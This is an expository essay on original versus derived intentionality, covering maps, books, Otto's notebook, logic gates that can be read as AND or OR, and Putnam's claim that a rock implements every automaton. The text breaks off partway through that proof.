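# Do maps, books, genes and machines mean or want anything themselves? Original and derived intentionality

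## What it is for a thing to be about something, or to be for something

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A map of a town has it, and so does a person's thought of that town. Both can misrepresent the town, for instance by putting the station on the wrong side of the river. But the map seems to be about the town only because somebody drew it to show the town and others use it that way, while the thought seems to be about the town without anyone giving it that role. Philosophers of mind have long disputed whether this difference is real and, if it is, on which side books, genes, circuits and computer programs fall. A parallel dispute concerns purposes. A chess program is for winning games, but winning may be the program's own aim or only the aim of the people who wrote it.

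Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, trace the word to medieval philosophers, who took it from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming at something. The philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano revived it in 1874 and claimed that all mental phenomena have intentionality and nothing else does, which philosophers call Brentano's thesis. Since he also held that no physical phenomenon could have intentionality, the mind could not be the brain. That conclusion is far from generally accepted today, and a map is a counterexample to the thesis as it stands, because it is about a town and is not mental. Oreffo (2019), in *Mentality as Nonderivative Intentionality*, avoids this problem by qualifying the thesis to say that all and only mental phenomena have intentionality that they do not inherit from some other representation. Most of the argument since has been over that qualification.

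Aboutness differs from ordinary relations, such as sitting next to someone, in two ways. First, two people must both exist for one to sit next to the other, but a thought or a map can be about something that doesn't exist. A person can want a two-ton diamond though there is no such stone, and a planner can draw a map of a town that nobody ever builds. Second, it can matter how the thing is described. In Dennett and Haugeland's example, Jones is secretly the Mad Strangler. Whoever sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, but someone who hopes that Jones will marry his sister need not hope that the Mad Strangler will. Anyone who wants to reduce aboutness to an ordinary physical link, such as cause and effect, has to account for both differences.

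### Intentionality, intention and purpose

In everyday English an intentional act is one that somebody does on purpose. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, sets this ordinary sense apart from the philosophical one, which concerns representation, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) calls the connection between intentionality and intending only peripheral. (Intension, with an s, is a different term again, from the theory of meaning: "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" pick out the same animals but differ in intension.)

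An intention is a commitment to bringing something about. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) follows Cohen and Levesque in defining it as "choice with commitment", and stresses that intending differs from wanting, since people can intend to exercise without wanting to. Someone committed in this way looks for a means, rules out conflicting plans and keeps track of whether their attempts succeed. Intentions have intentionality. An intention to visit the town is about a visit to the town, and Allen notes that someone can intend to capture a unicorn even though there are none. Beliefs, fears and hopes also have intentionality, but they need not commit anyone to anything.

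A purpose is what a thing is for. A heart is for pumping blood but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* points out, it is not about anything. Oreffo uses plants that grow toward the sun to show that something can aim at an object, in a sense, without representing it. A computer program therefore involves three separate things: the programmer's intention, which is the plan for the program; the program's purpose, which is what it is for; and its content, which is what its stored symbols represent.

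### Content and error

The content of a state or a mark is what it represents, which is why the state or mark can be correct or incorrect. Two different states can have the same content, such as the belief that it will not rain tomorrow and the hope that it will not. Elizabeth Anscombe made a related point in 1957 with a shopping list. A shopper buys what is on the list, while a detective who follows the shopper writes down what goes into the basket. The two lists may match word for word, so the marks on the paper do not determine what kind of mistake has been made when a list does not match the basket. The shopper's mistake is in the shopping, while the detective's is in the writing.

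A state or mark misrepresents when the world does not match its content. Many philosophers think that something can represent only if it can also misrepresent. Smoke is a sign of fire but cannot misrepresent it, whereas a person can say "fire" when nothing is burning.

This is a problem for the simplest physical account of content, on which a mental state represents whatever causes it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains. Suppose Joan catches sight of a small fox and takes it for a cat. Since a fox caused her mental state, the account implies that foxes are among the things the state represents. Its content is then "a cat or a small fox", so Joan has made no mistake. The same reasoning would make every other apparent error correct too. Something besides the list of causes has to determine which causes a state represents.

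At least for instruments, purpose can set the standard for what counts as an error. The height of a mercury column varies with the temperature whether or not anyone looks at it. If the thermometer reads 22°C in a colder room, the reading is wrong only in relation to what the thermometer is for. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) contrasts this with a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there is none. In Keshet's view, the person is mistaken but the thermometer is merely malfunctioning, and its reading is about the temperature only because designers and users interpret it that way. The contrast is intuitive, but it will not persuade those philosophers who hold that a false belief also results from something failing to perform its function.

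### Derived, original and intrinsic

Derived intentionality is aboutness that a thing has only because something else with intentionality gave it that aboutness. Ellis, in *Intentionality*, imagines coming across a slab of rock whose natural markings happen to match the layout of a town. The match is a coincidence, so it would be a stretch to say that the slab represents the town. Ellis then makes a stencil of the markings and gives it to a friend who is going there. Now the markings do represent the town, because somebody means them to, even though their shape hasn't changed. Oreffo defines the idea more exactly. A representation is derivative if and only if the fact that some other representation represents is at least part of what makes it represent.

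Original intentionality is aboutness that does not come from any other intentionality, while intrinsic intentionality is aboutness that does not depend on anyone's interpretation. Writers often treat the two as the same. Ellis defines original intentionality as the kind intrinsic to a mind, and Keshet opposes "intrinsic" to "derived" as if these were the only two options. A reader's comment under the essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman* usefully distinguishes original from intrinsic intentionality.

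A thought's intentionality can be intrinsic without being original. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, allows that people might build a machine with neurons, axons and dendrites sufficiently like ours, and that such a machine could think. Its thought of a town would be about the town whether or not anybody interpreted it that way, but the machine would have thoughts only because its builders planned it.

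The opposite case, aboutness that is original but not intrinsic, is harder to find and depends on a contested theory. Nobody designed the frog, so if a state of its visual system is about a fly, no earlier mind gave it that content. According to the theory, all it means for the state to be about a fly is that observers best explain the frog's behaviour by describing it that way, so the aboutness is not intrinsic. A defender of the theory may reply that the frog need only be explicable in this way, whether or not anyone ever explains it. It is then unclear how much the content depends on interpreters.

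The artificial brain also shows that "brought about" is ambiguous. Its builders cause it to exist, but they need not decide what it will think about, and their plans may play no part in making a later thought be about the town. On Oreffo's definition, such a thought would not be derivative. So the fact that people made something does not by itself show that its meanings are really theirs.

### The replay view

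The replay view is the claim that a machine's apparent purposes and meanings are only those its makers or users put in. In his paper, Searle makes a version of this claim about both. He writes that whatever intentionality computers appear to have is "solely in the minds of those who program them and ...". He also regards tools as extensions of our purposes, which is why people find it natural to say that an automatic door "knows" when to open.

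Dennett and Haugeland's article develops the thought with an encyclopedia, which contains information about thousands of things, but only as a device for its readers. Suppose someone puts the text into a computer and turns the index into a question-answering system. A naive user might take it for a person, but it is still a tool, with no goal except the artificial one of answering correctly. A chess computer has rather less slavish goals, such as beating its opponent and perhaps concealing what it "knows". Some of its internal states represent the position on the board, and some of its processes investigate possible continuations. The thought is that all of this still derives from us. The article calls this a persuasive theme and "not really an argument". That seems fair, since nothing in the example shows which feature of the chess computer makes its goals derived.

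In a current version of this view, Keshet argues that the apparent intentionality of language models is derived and that their outputs express no commitment of the models' own. Language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. They compute probabilities for the possible continuations and sample from them, and Keshet denies that this random variation amounts to choosing.

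A thing could have meanings of its own without having purposes of its own, or the reverse. A hired guide understands the town but walks wherever the client wants to go. A machine might likewise have contents of its own while all its goals came from people. Or it might come to pursue an end that nobody planned, while the symbols in its memory meant only what its users took them to mean.

### Three families of answer

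Searle holds that only minds have intentionality of their own, and that minds require brains or machines with equivalent causal powers. He considers intentionality a biological phenomenon, like lactation or photosynthesis, and uses the Chinese room thought experiment to argue that no program is sufficient for it. On his account, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, linguistic meaning is derived intentionality that rests on the intrinsic intentionality of the mind or brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* connects related views that put consciousness first with Brentano and his student Edmund Husserl, who conceived of intentionality primarily as a conscious phenomenon. Searle's position does allow animals and artificial brains to have intentionality. Its weakness is that it gives little help with an unfamiliar machine, because Searle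 leaves it to empirical research whether some other chemistry could have the required causal powers.

Daniel Dennett is an interpretationist: he holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if supposing so explains its behaviour well. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that he applies this strategy to humans, animals, machines and hypothetical aliens, but warns that describing a system in these terms does not prove it has intentionality. Dennett denies that human thought has a privileged kind of aboutness. If a shopper memorises a list instead of writing it down, he maintains, whatever stores the items in the brain has the same status as ink on paper. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) also rejects the original/derived distinction, for both silicon and biological tissue. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) objects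 that Dennett appears to argue for several different claims and establishes none of them for thoughts. Two of these, that humans have only derived intentionality and that there is no distinction between original and derived, are hard to reconcile, since without the distinction it is hard to see what "only derived" could mean.

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske look to history instead. A thing's proper function is the effect for which selection favoured it or its ancestors. A damaged heart that cannot pump is still for pumping, so this account allows for failure, which bare causes did not in Joan's case. Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, while Millikan gives more weight to the mechanism that uses the representation. Dretske also allowed functions that an animal acquires by conditioning, so the selection need not take place over evolutionary time.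 As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a theory of original intentionality is circular if its functions depend on somebody's intentions, so it cannot rely on functions like a thermometer's. Tyler Burge has objected that fulfilling a biological function is practical success, which is different from accuracy.

These answers lead to different verdicts on the replay view. Searle accepts it for any machine whose only claim to intentionality is its program. Dennett can accept that a chess computer's goals are derived, because he thinks ours are too. For Millikan and Dretske, much depends on how a state got its function, so a machine that learns is a harder case than one that follows a plan its makers wrote out in full.

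### What reading might require

People say that a computer reads a file and that a cell reads a gene. In its weakest sense, "reading" means decoding by rule. Ellis describes a translation program that matches English words and phrases with stored Chinese ones and puts the results in the right order. The program could follow its rules equally well if the words stood for nothing, and Ellis supposes that most people would deny that it understands either language.

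A stronger sense requires the reader to use the content to guide action and to be open to correction. A walker who follows a map to a bridge, finds the bridge gone and crosses it off the map does both. A delivery robot that changes its route and updates its stored street plan also does both, in some fashion. But if a technician has to notice the error and fix the plan, the robot is open to correction only in the way a book is when its publisher prints a new edition.

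The strongest sense is conscious understanding, the sense in which Searle understands a story in English and his adding machine understands nothing. Keshet similarly requires that the content have meaning for the subject entertaining it. Ned Block's distinction shows how this might go beyond guidance and correction. A state can be available for reasoning and for controlling action and speech without that settling whether there is anything it is like to be in that state. A robot could therefore pass the walker's test without showing that it consciously understands anything.

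### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to each case from here on. It helps to ask them separately, because a thing may resemble a map in one respect and a thought in another.

1. What fixes its content? For Ellis's stencil the answer is the intention of the person who made it. Other candidates are causes, a history of selection or learning, and the use that a system makes of its own states.
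2. By whose standard can it be wrong? A thermometer goes wrong by the standard of people who want to know the temperature. Joan goes wrong about the fox even if nobody else ever takes an interest in what she saw.
3. For whom does the content matter? A wrong map may cost the walker an hour, and it costs the map nothing.
4. Would the content change if the makers' intentions changed? Imagine two towns with exactly the same street plan. Had the cartographer set out to draw the other one, the same lines on the same sheet would have been a map of that town. A resident's thought of her own town would not switch to its twin because of anything her parents or teachers had planned.

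## Maps and books: what makes marks mean something

Marks can match a town without being a map of it, as the markings on Ellis's slab match Twin Peaks, Washington, before anyone makes a stencil of them. The match is an isomorphism, meaning that each part of the pattern corresponds to exactly one part of the town. Hilary Putnam's *Brains in a vat*, first published in 1981, opens with a similar case. An ant crawls across a patch of sand, and by chance its trail curves and crosses itself until it looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam expects most people to say, on a little reflection, that the ant has not drawn Churchill. It has never seen him, or even a picture of him, and it did not intend to depict him.

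Both cases involve a likeness that does not yet represent anything, so they are a good test for theories of what makes something a map. A sheet of paper might be a map of a town because it resembles the town, because its maker meant it to show the town, or because of what it is for and how people use it.

### Resemblance

The simplest resemblance view, as Kortbein sets it out in *Nelson Goodman, "Reality Remade"*, is that one thing represents another if and only if it appreciably resembles it. In another version, one thing represents another to the extent that it resembles it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman attacked this view in *Languages of Art* (1968), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) counts among the books that changed the analytic approach to art.

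Goodman's best-known objection to explaining representation by resemblance is that resemblance is symmetric and representation is not. A town resembles its map as much as the map resembles the town, but nobody would say that the town represents the map. Resemblance is also reflexive, since everything resembles itself perfectly, but hardly any map is a map of itself. And two prints of the same map look far more like each other than like any streets, yet both are about the streets.

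A defender of resemblance could argue more weakly that something else makes the sheet stand for the town, and resemblance then makes it a map rather than a name. Goodman rejected this too, because he thought that people notice the likeness because they have learned to read the picture. Later resemblance theorists disagree, and they developed much of their present position in answering him. The weaker claim is plausible for maps, at least. A walker with an unfamiliar map can work out that the church is north of the bridge, which would be hard to explain if the layout on the paper had nothing to do with the layout on the ground. But even if the weaker claim is right, resemblance explains only why a map is so informative about its town, and something else has to explain why it is about that town at all.

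### Intention and use

For Ellis, a map gets its meaning from someone's intention, so its intentionality is only derived. The slab and the ant's trail lack meaning because nobody meant anything by them. The intention can come from a user instead of a maker. If Ellis had dragged the slab to Twin Peaks and steered by it, it would presumably have served as a map even though nobody had drawn it.

Putnam points out that this answer assumes that a person who intends a drawing to show Churchill can already think about Churchill. The answer therefore explains how the drawing can be about him by relying on a thought that is already about him. This is no objection for maps, because relying on thought in this way is what "derived" means. But explaining all thoughts this way would require an endless series of earlier thoughts.

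*Norms of Intentionality* argues that marks get their meaning from their function. A sheet of paper is a map of Eugene, Oregon, rather than a chair because its purpose is to match the layout of Eugene, whereas a chair's purpose is to support a sitter. Its purpose also makes it a map of Eugene rather than of Portland. Most artefacts get their purposes from the intentions of designers or users, but the paper describes an exception. The members of a society believe that epidemics show the gods' anger, and they use a substance to purify themselves before the gods. The substance kills bacteria, and the custom persists because it reduces disease. So killing bacteria may well be the substance's purpose, even though nobody in the society has heard of bacteria.

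In the paper's most useful example, Joe tries to draw a detailed map of Eugene from memory, and Frank bets him that he will get some significant details wrong. Meanwhile José, a city planner, draws up a plan that keeps most of Eugene as it is. By coincidence, the two sheets are identical, molecule for molecule, and they differ from the real city only where José proposes changes. Joe has lost his bet, but José has made no mistake. The marks and their likeness to Eugene are the same in both cases, so neither can explain this difference. It arises because Joe's sheet is supposed to match the city, while the city is supposed to be changed to match José's. Anscombe's shopping list and the detective's record differ in the same way.

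*Norms of Intentionality* accepts that some causal link between Eugene and the paper is probably necessary for the marks to mean something, but denies that it is enough. A map can be so inaccurate that its lines hardly depend on the real streets and still be a map, and a blueprint is still a blueprint even if nobody ever has a serious motive to build from it.

### A misplaced bridge

Suppose a town's only bridge is at the end of Church Street, but a printed map puts it two blocks away, at the end of Mill Street. A walker follows the map to Mill Street and finds no bridge there.

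It is hard to explain on the resemblance view what is wrong with a map that misplaces a bridge. If a sheet represents a town to the extent that it resembles it, the misplaced bridge makes the sheet represent the town slightly less, rather than represent it wrongly. The sheet also exactly resembles a possible town whose bridge is at the end of Mill Street. If such a town exists on another continent, the view implies that the sheet is a flawless map of it. Joan's fox raised the same difficulty for the causal account of content. On both theories, what a representation is about depends on what it matches, so a mismatch can never count as an error about the right thing.

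The cartographer's intention determines which town the map represents before anyone compares the two, so the map can be wrong about that town. The cartographer meant to show where this town's bridge is, and failed. The map's function also determines in advance which town it represents. The map is for guiding people around this town, and it failed to do so when it led someone to a riverbank with no bridge.

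A map can be accurate for its maker's purpose but wrong for its users' purpose, however. Suppose the cartographer drew the bridge correctly in 1900, and the town tore it down in 1950 and built another one elsewhere. The map is still accurate as a record of the town in 1900, which is what the cartographer meant it to be. If a shop sells a reprint today as a guide for visitors, the reprint is wrong. Map publishers have also been known to draw streets that do not exist, to catch rivals who copy their work. An invented street is where the publisher wanted it, and it is a mistake only for people using the map to find their way.

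It follows that the maker has less authority over a map than Ellis's example suggests. Once ten thousand copies are in use, the cartographer cannot turn them into maps of the town's distant twin by a change of mind. The content still depends on people, but it depends on what they do with the map as well as on what its maker had in mind. (With a map that nobody drew, such as those that researchers have found inside neural networks, there is only the use to go on.)

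### The encyclopedia that answers questions

Resemblance matters even less in books. The word "bridge" looks nothing like a bridge. The philosophers Adams and Aizawa (2001) note in *The bounds of cognition* that strings of printed symbols get their meaning from conventional associations.

The encyclopedia in Dennett and Haugeland's article gets its content this way, even after someone turns it into a question-answering system. The conventions of English determine what its answers mean, and if the entry on the town places the bridge at the end of Mill Street, so does the answer.

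Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, considers the view that a computer's symbols borrow their meaning from people, as smoke signals and writing do, and asks what it would take for a machine to mean something itself. A book "pays no attention" to its own statements, which he gives as one reason why readers attribute them to the author. A perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them and revise them in the light of counter-evidence, which would suggest that they really were its own. Haugeland also considers the idea that nothing can mean what it says unless it has a stake in the matter. He thinks that behaviour would count here too. If a robot seemed disappointed, embarrassed or affectionate in the appropriate circumstances, it would be very hard to insist that it was an unfeeling piece of metal.

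The automated encyclopedia does none of these things. If one user complains that the bridge is at the end of Church Street, the next user still gets the old answer. Dennett, who takes the example from Haugeland, accepts that the encyclopedia's content is derived but thinks an artefact could have the same kind of intentionality as people. Haugeland's test allows for that, because the encyclopedia fails it by not doing these things, and a different artefact might do them.

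### Tables that nobody reads

The encyclopedia has readers, but Popper (1968) argues in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* that a book doesn't need them. He distinguishes a world of physical objects, a world of mental states and a "third world" of theories, problems, arguments and the contents of books and libraries. To show how much this third world matters, he imagines two disasters in which people lose all their machines and tools and everything they know about using them. If the libraries and the capacity to learn from books survive, civilisation may recover after much suffering. If the libraries are destroyed too, Popper expects that it will not re-emerge for many millennia.

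Popper's main example is a series of books of logarithms that a computer calculates and prints, to perhaps 50 decimal places. The books go out to libraries, but people find them too cumbersome to use, and nobody ever looks at many of the figures. Popper holds that each figure still contains objective knowledge. Visitors from space might find the tables and decipher them long after humans have died out. He concludes that a book needs no thinking author or actual reader, as long as somebody could in principle decipher it.

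Popper is surely right that a book has content before anyone opens it. Suppose a computer prints a table of logarithms and gets the 37th decimal of one wrong. The figure is wrong even if nobody ever consults that page. But the table still depends on people, because somebody programmed the computer to calculate logarithms and people adopted the decimal notation it prints. Without the program and the notation, the wrong digit would be just a shape. A photocopier also produces meaningful pages without understanding them, though machines that compose new sentences raise further questions.

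Popper's own analogies support the same conclusion. He says a deserted wasps' nest is still a wasps' nest, and a book is still a book even if nobody ever reads it. That seems true, but the nest is a nest because wasps built it to live in. He also describes a nesting box in his garden that birds seemed not to notice for some years, until some blue tits began to build in it and soon gave up. Popper argues that whether the box is suitable for birds is an objective question that doesn't depend on whether any bird moves in. But the same is true of a hole in a tree, which nobody made for birds. Ellis's slab is like the hole. It would be suitable for use as a map, but it isn't one.

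This is a difficulty for Popper's test, because a passer-by could "decipher" the slab as a map of Twin Peaks or the ant's trail as a portrait of Churchill. Both would then seem to have content before anyone had done anything with them. Popper could reply that deciphering means recovering content that is already there, rather than reading it in. In that case, whatever put the content there makes the marks meaningful, and they can be deciphered as a result.

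### A record in space and an unknown script

If visitors from space could decipher the tables, how much of the content would be in the tables, and how much would the visitors bring with them? Douglas Hofstadter discusses this in *When Is One Thing Not Always the Same?*, from his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He imagines that somebody launches a record of a Bach sonata out of the solar system. Its finders might gather from its shape that it is an artefact, guess that the grooves store something and build a machine that turns them into sound. Hofstadter thinks they would still be a long way from deciphering it, because the sounds would also have to evoke in them something analogous to the emotions that human listeners feel.

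Hofstadter distinguishes three layers in any message. The frame message is that the object is a message. The outer message consists of the clues to how to decode it, and the inner message is what the sender wanted to get across. When someone finds a sealed bottle on a beach with a dry sheet of paper inside, the frame message is obvious. The outer message might be that the writing is in Japanese. Adding a sentence in Japanese to explain this would be useless, since anyone who could read the sentence would already know. The sender always has to rely on the finder to work out the outer message.

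Hofstadter proposes that meaning is part of an object to the extent that the object "acts upon intelligence in a predictable way". The finder may seem to supply the meaning, as a jukebox supplies a song when a customer presses two buttons. The song is stored in the machine, not in the buttons. A record player works differently because each sound corresponds to a particular stretch of groove, and a different record on the same player gives different music. But if jukeboxes occurred naturally all over the universe, and the buttons A-5 set off the same song in every one, people would probably call that song the inherent meaning of A-5.

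Inherent meaning, then, comes in degrees. A Bach sonata is full of patterns that an alien listener might pick up unaided. John Cage's *Imaginary Landscape No. 4*, in which 24 performers turn the knobs of 12 radios according to chance, makes sense only to someone who knows which traditions Cage was rebelling against. Length matters too. Nobody could learn anything from a metal plaque with two dots on it, one above the other, but if the plaque had rows of 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and 34 dots, a finder could infer that each number is the sum of the two before it.

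Ancient scripts are Hofstadter's best evidence. Rival teams of scholars may work on one for decades, but he thinks their work doesn't put the meaning into the text, because the result seems inevitable. If one group had failed, another would eventually have come up with the same reading. The decipherment of Linear B, a Bronze Age script from Crete and mainland Greece, supports his view. Michael Ventris, who deciphered it in 1952, had long expected its language to be related to Etruscan, but it turned out to be Greek.

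Haugeland's account of interpretation helps explain why scholars converge on a reading. Someone who assigns values at random to the symbols of an unknown system of arithmetic will get mostly false equations, or "arithmetic salad". The right assignment makes the equations consistently true and even lets the interpreter predict how an unfinished one will end. Outside mathematics, truth is not enough, and a reading must meet the vaguer standard of making sense. Even so, a wrong reading of a long text should eventually stop making sense.

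All of this shows that decipherers discover what a text means, but not that readers' agreement gives the text its meaning. The seeds in a sunflower head form spirals, and the numbers of spirals usually belong to the same series as the dots on the plaque. Everybody who counts them gets the same result, but a sunflower is not a message about arithmetic. Agreement isn't necessary for meaning either. A potter may have scratched two signs into a jar to show whose it was, in a script of which nothing else survives. Nobody will ever work out the owner's name from them, but they are still a name. Popper might say that someone who knew the language could in principle decipher the signs. That is true, but it again makes the potter's language the source of the content.

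Hofstadter compares inherent meaning to mass, which physicists took to be intrinsic because, unlike weight, it does not vary with gravity. He admits that his argument would be circular if "intelligence" could only mean whatever gets the same meaning from symbols as humans do. Even if he could define intelligence independently, a record's meaning would still depend on how minds respond to it, so it would not be intrinsic in the philosophers' sense.

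The unread book therefore has content, and it can be wrong even if nobody notices. Both facts depend on the people who established its language and on those who wrote it or programmed the machine that wrote it, even after those people are dead. But the book's mistakes affect no one while it stays unread.

### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) describes Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who carries a notebook everywhere and writes down whatever he learns. He relies on the notebook, so mistakes in it make a great deal of difference to him. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, finds that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Inga hears about the same exhibition, recalls the address and walks there too. She clearly believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue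 that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry plays the same role for him as Inga's memory plays for her.

Not every book that someone consults is part of that person's mind. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case. He rarely acts without checking the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information, he accepts it automatically, and he consciously endorsed it in the past, though they regard this last feature as debatable. A traveller who looks something up once in a guidebook doesn't meet these conditions. Clark and Chalmers also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake as the museum's address. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, and they say he believes the museum is there, so his belief differs from Otto's because their notebooks differ.

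Adams and Aizawa reply that cognitive processes, such as remembering and thinking, must involve content that is not derived. Inga's recollection has such content. Otto's notes mean what they do only by convention, so they are neither beliefs nor memories. Adams and Aizawa also point out that Otto has to turn pages and read, while Inga does not. They accept that cognition could have extended outside the skull, much as digestion begins outside the body in some spiders, which inject enzymes into their prey. But they hold that, as a matter of empirical fact, it does not. In a later reply to Clark, *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, they add that close contact with a mind does not make a thing part of that mind, just as the nerve that controls a muscle is not part of the muscle.

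Clark's counter-example to Adams and Aizawa's condition is a set of Euler circles, the overlapping circles used to show how sets are related. The overlap represents shared members by convention, but a person can picture the circles while solving a problem, and that is certainly thinking. Adams and Aizawa answer that the convention is only part of the history of the image. People would have no mental images of cars if nobody had invented the car, but it doesn't follow that the invention gives those images their content. They also argue that a community can agree that a yellow flag will mean surrender, but cannot agree on what the firing of a particular set of neurons will mean, because nobody can pick out the right neurons. This second argument is weaker because it depends on what people can do at present, and Adams and Aizawa concede that future technology might change that.

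Menary (2010) objects that Adams and Aizawa have no naturalistic theory of what determines non-derived content, and questions whether the distinction between derived and non-derived content matters to cognition. Adams and Aizawa can point to several candidate theories, including Dretske's and Millikan's, but they acknowledge that philosophers disagree about what non-derived content is. In *Defending Non-Derived Content* they argue that something must have it. If thoughts got their content from language, the content of language would not be derived from thoughts. This is a reasonable argument that derivation has to stop somewhere, but it does not show that derivation stops in the brain.

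The case against Otto has a further gap. Adams and Aizawa explain that their condition excludes only processes with no underived content, and that a cognitive state can include derived content too. Otto uses his brain as well as his notebook to look up the address, so the process as a whole meets the condition. To exclude the notebook, Adams and Aizawa have to consider it separately, but Clark and Chalmers dispute whether it should be considered that way. The condition therefore cannot settle the matter by itself, and the case depends largely on the differences between remembering and reading.

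Adams and Aizawa have a stronger case about the ink. If Otto had kept his notes in a private code in which "53" stood for 51, the same marks would have given a different address, and he would have walked to a different street. Clark and Chalmers can accept this, since their argument is about the role the entry plays in Otto's life, not how the marks came to mean what they do.

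## A logic gate that can be read as AND or as OR

If Otto had kept his notes in a private code, he would have read the same ink marks as directions to a different street. Changing the code used to read a computer circuit can even change which calculation the circuit performs, as a single logic gate shows.

A logic gate is a small electronic circuit whose output voltage depends on the voltages at its inputs. Each wire normally sits at one of two levels, low (0 volts, say) or high (5 volts). Take a gate with two inputs whose output is high only if both inputs are high. This table covers everything it does:

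| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | low |
| low | high | low |
| high | low | low |
| high | high | high |

The gate computes a logical function only when somebody lets the two voltages stand for 1 and 0, or for "true" and "false". By the usual convention, called "positive logic", high stands for 1. The output is then 1 only if both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. The opposite convention, "negative logic", works equally well, and engineers use it too. It lets low stand for 1 and high for 0. The output is then 0 only if both inputs are 0, so it is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, and the same gate computes OR.

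Suppose each input comes from a sensor whose voltage is high when a door is closed. The output is then high only when both doors are closed, so someone who wants to know whether the building is shut will think of the gate as AND. Someone who worries about open doors may treat low voltage as 1, because it indicates an open door. For that person, the output is 1 if at least one door is open, so the gate is OR. Both people can use the same gate because at least one door is open whenever the doors are not both closed.

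An engineer can also reverse the labels at the inputs only, which gives NOR (1 only if neither input is 1), or at the output only, which gives NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1).

| Voltages | High = 1 throughout | Low = 1 throughout | Low = 1 at the inputs only | Low = 1 at the output only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low, low → low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 0 | 0, 0 → 1 |
| low, high → low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
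| high, low → low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, high → high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 1 | 1, 1 → 0 |
| Function | AND | OR | NOR | NAND |

Relabelling can turn the gate into only eight of the 16 logical functions of two inputs, even if each of the three wires is labelled separately. XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one input is 1, is not among the eight. However the wires are labelled, the gate's output has one value in three rows of the table and the other value in the fourth, whereas XOR gives two 1s and two 0s.

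The physics therefore narrows down which logical function the gate computes, but not to a single one. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy of computation, and *Teleofunction in the service of computational individuation* lists discussions of it going back to Ned Block in 1990. Testing the gate cannot expose a wrong labelling, because even a wrong labelling gives a valid truth table. A wrong reading of an unknown script, by contrast, eventually stops making sense.

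### Three voltages instead of two

Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, describes a gate that can be read as AND or as OR even if high always counts as 1 and low as 0. The gate responds to three ranges of voltage: low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6 volts) and high (7–10 volts). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. To describe it with only two digits, someone has to group medium with either low or high.

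| Inputs (in either order) | Output | Medium counts as 0 | Medium counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, medium | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, low | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Function | | AND | OR |

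Shagrir then combines this gate with another one, whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and medium otherwise. If medium counts as 0, the added gate computes XOR, and if medium counts as 1, it computes OR. When both gates receive the same two high voltages, the original gate's output is high and the added gate's output is medium. If medium counts as 0, the outputs are "10", which is 2 in binary, so the circuit has added 1 and 1. If medium counts as 1, the outputs are "11", and the circuit is just a pair of OR gates.

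The method works for circuits of any size. In principle, engineers could build a large computer that runs one program when its voltages are grouped one way and a different, equally complicated program when they are grouped the other way. Shagrir accepts that such a machine might be expensive and inefficient, and that ordinary physical systems may often implement only one program of a given complexity.

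He also describes a gate that computes AND on both groupings. When both its inputs are medium, it computes 0 AND 0 = 0 on one grouping and 1 AND 1 = 1 on the other. So knowing which function a device computes is not always enough to determine what it is computing at a given moment.

### A wall that runs a word processor

Some philosophers have claimed that the choice of reading is practically unlimited. Searle (2002), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a 1990 address, argues that on the standard definition of computation, any program is running on any object that is complex enough. On that definition, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same formal structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

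Hilary Putnam had offered a proof of a similar claim in his book *Representation and Reality* (1988). An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, as they affect nearly everything. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule that says which state follows which. Putnam's theorem is that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof, which goes as follows for a rock and an automaton that takes no input:

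1. Choose an automaton, such as one that alternates between state A and state B, and a period of time, such as the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07. If it changes state every minute, the automaton should go through A, B, A, B, A, B, A.
2. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because it is always exposed to changing radiation and gravity from its surroundings. The states it passes through in the first minute, s1, therefore do not overlap with those of the second minute, s2, or with those of any other minute up to s7.
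3. Say that the rock is in state *a* whenever it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and in state *b* whenever it is in s2, s4 or s6.
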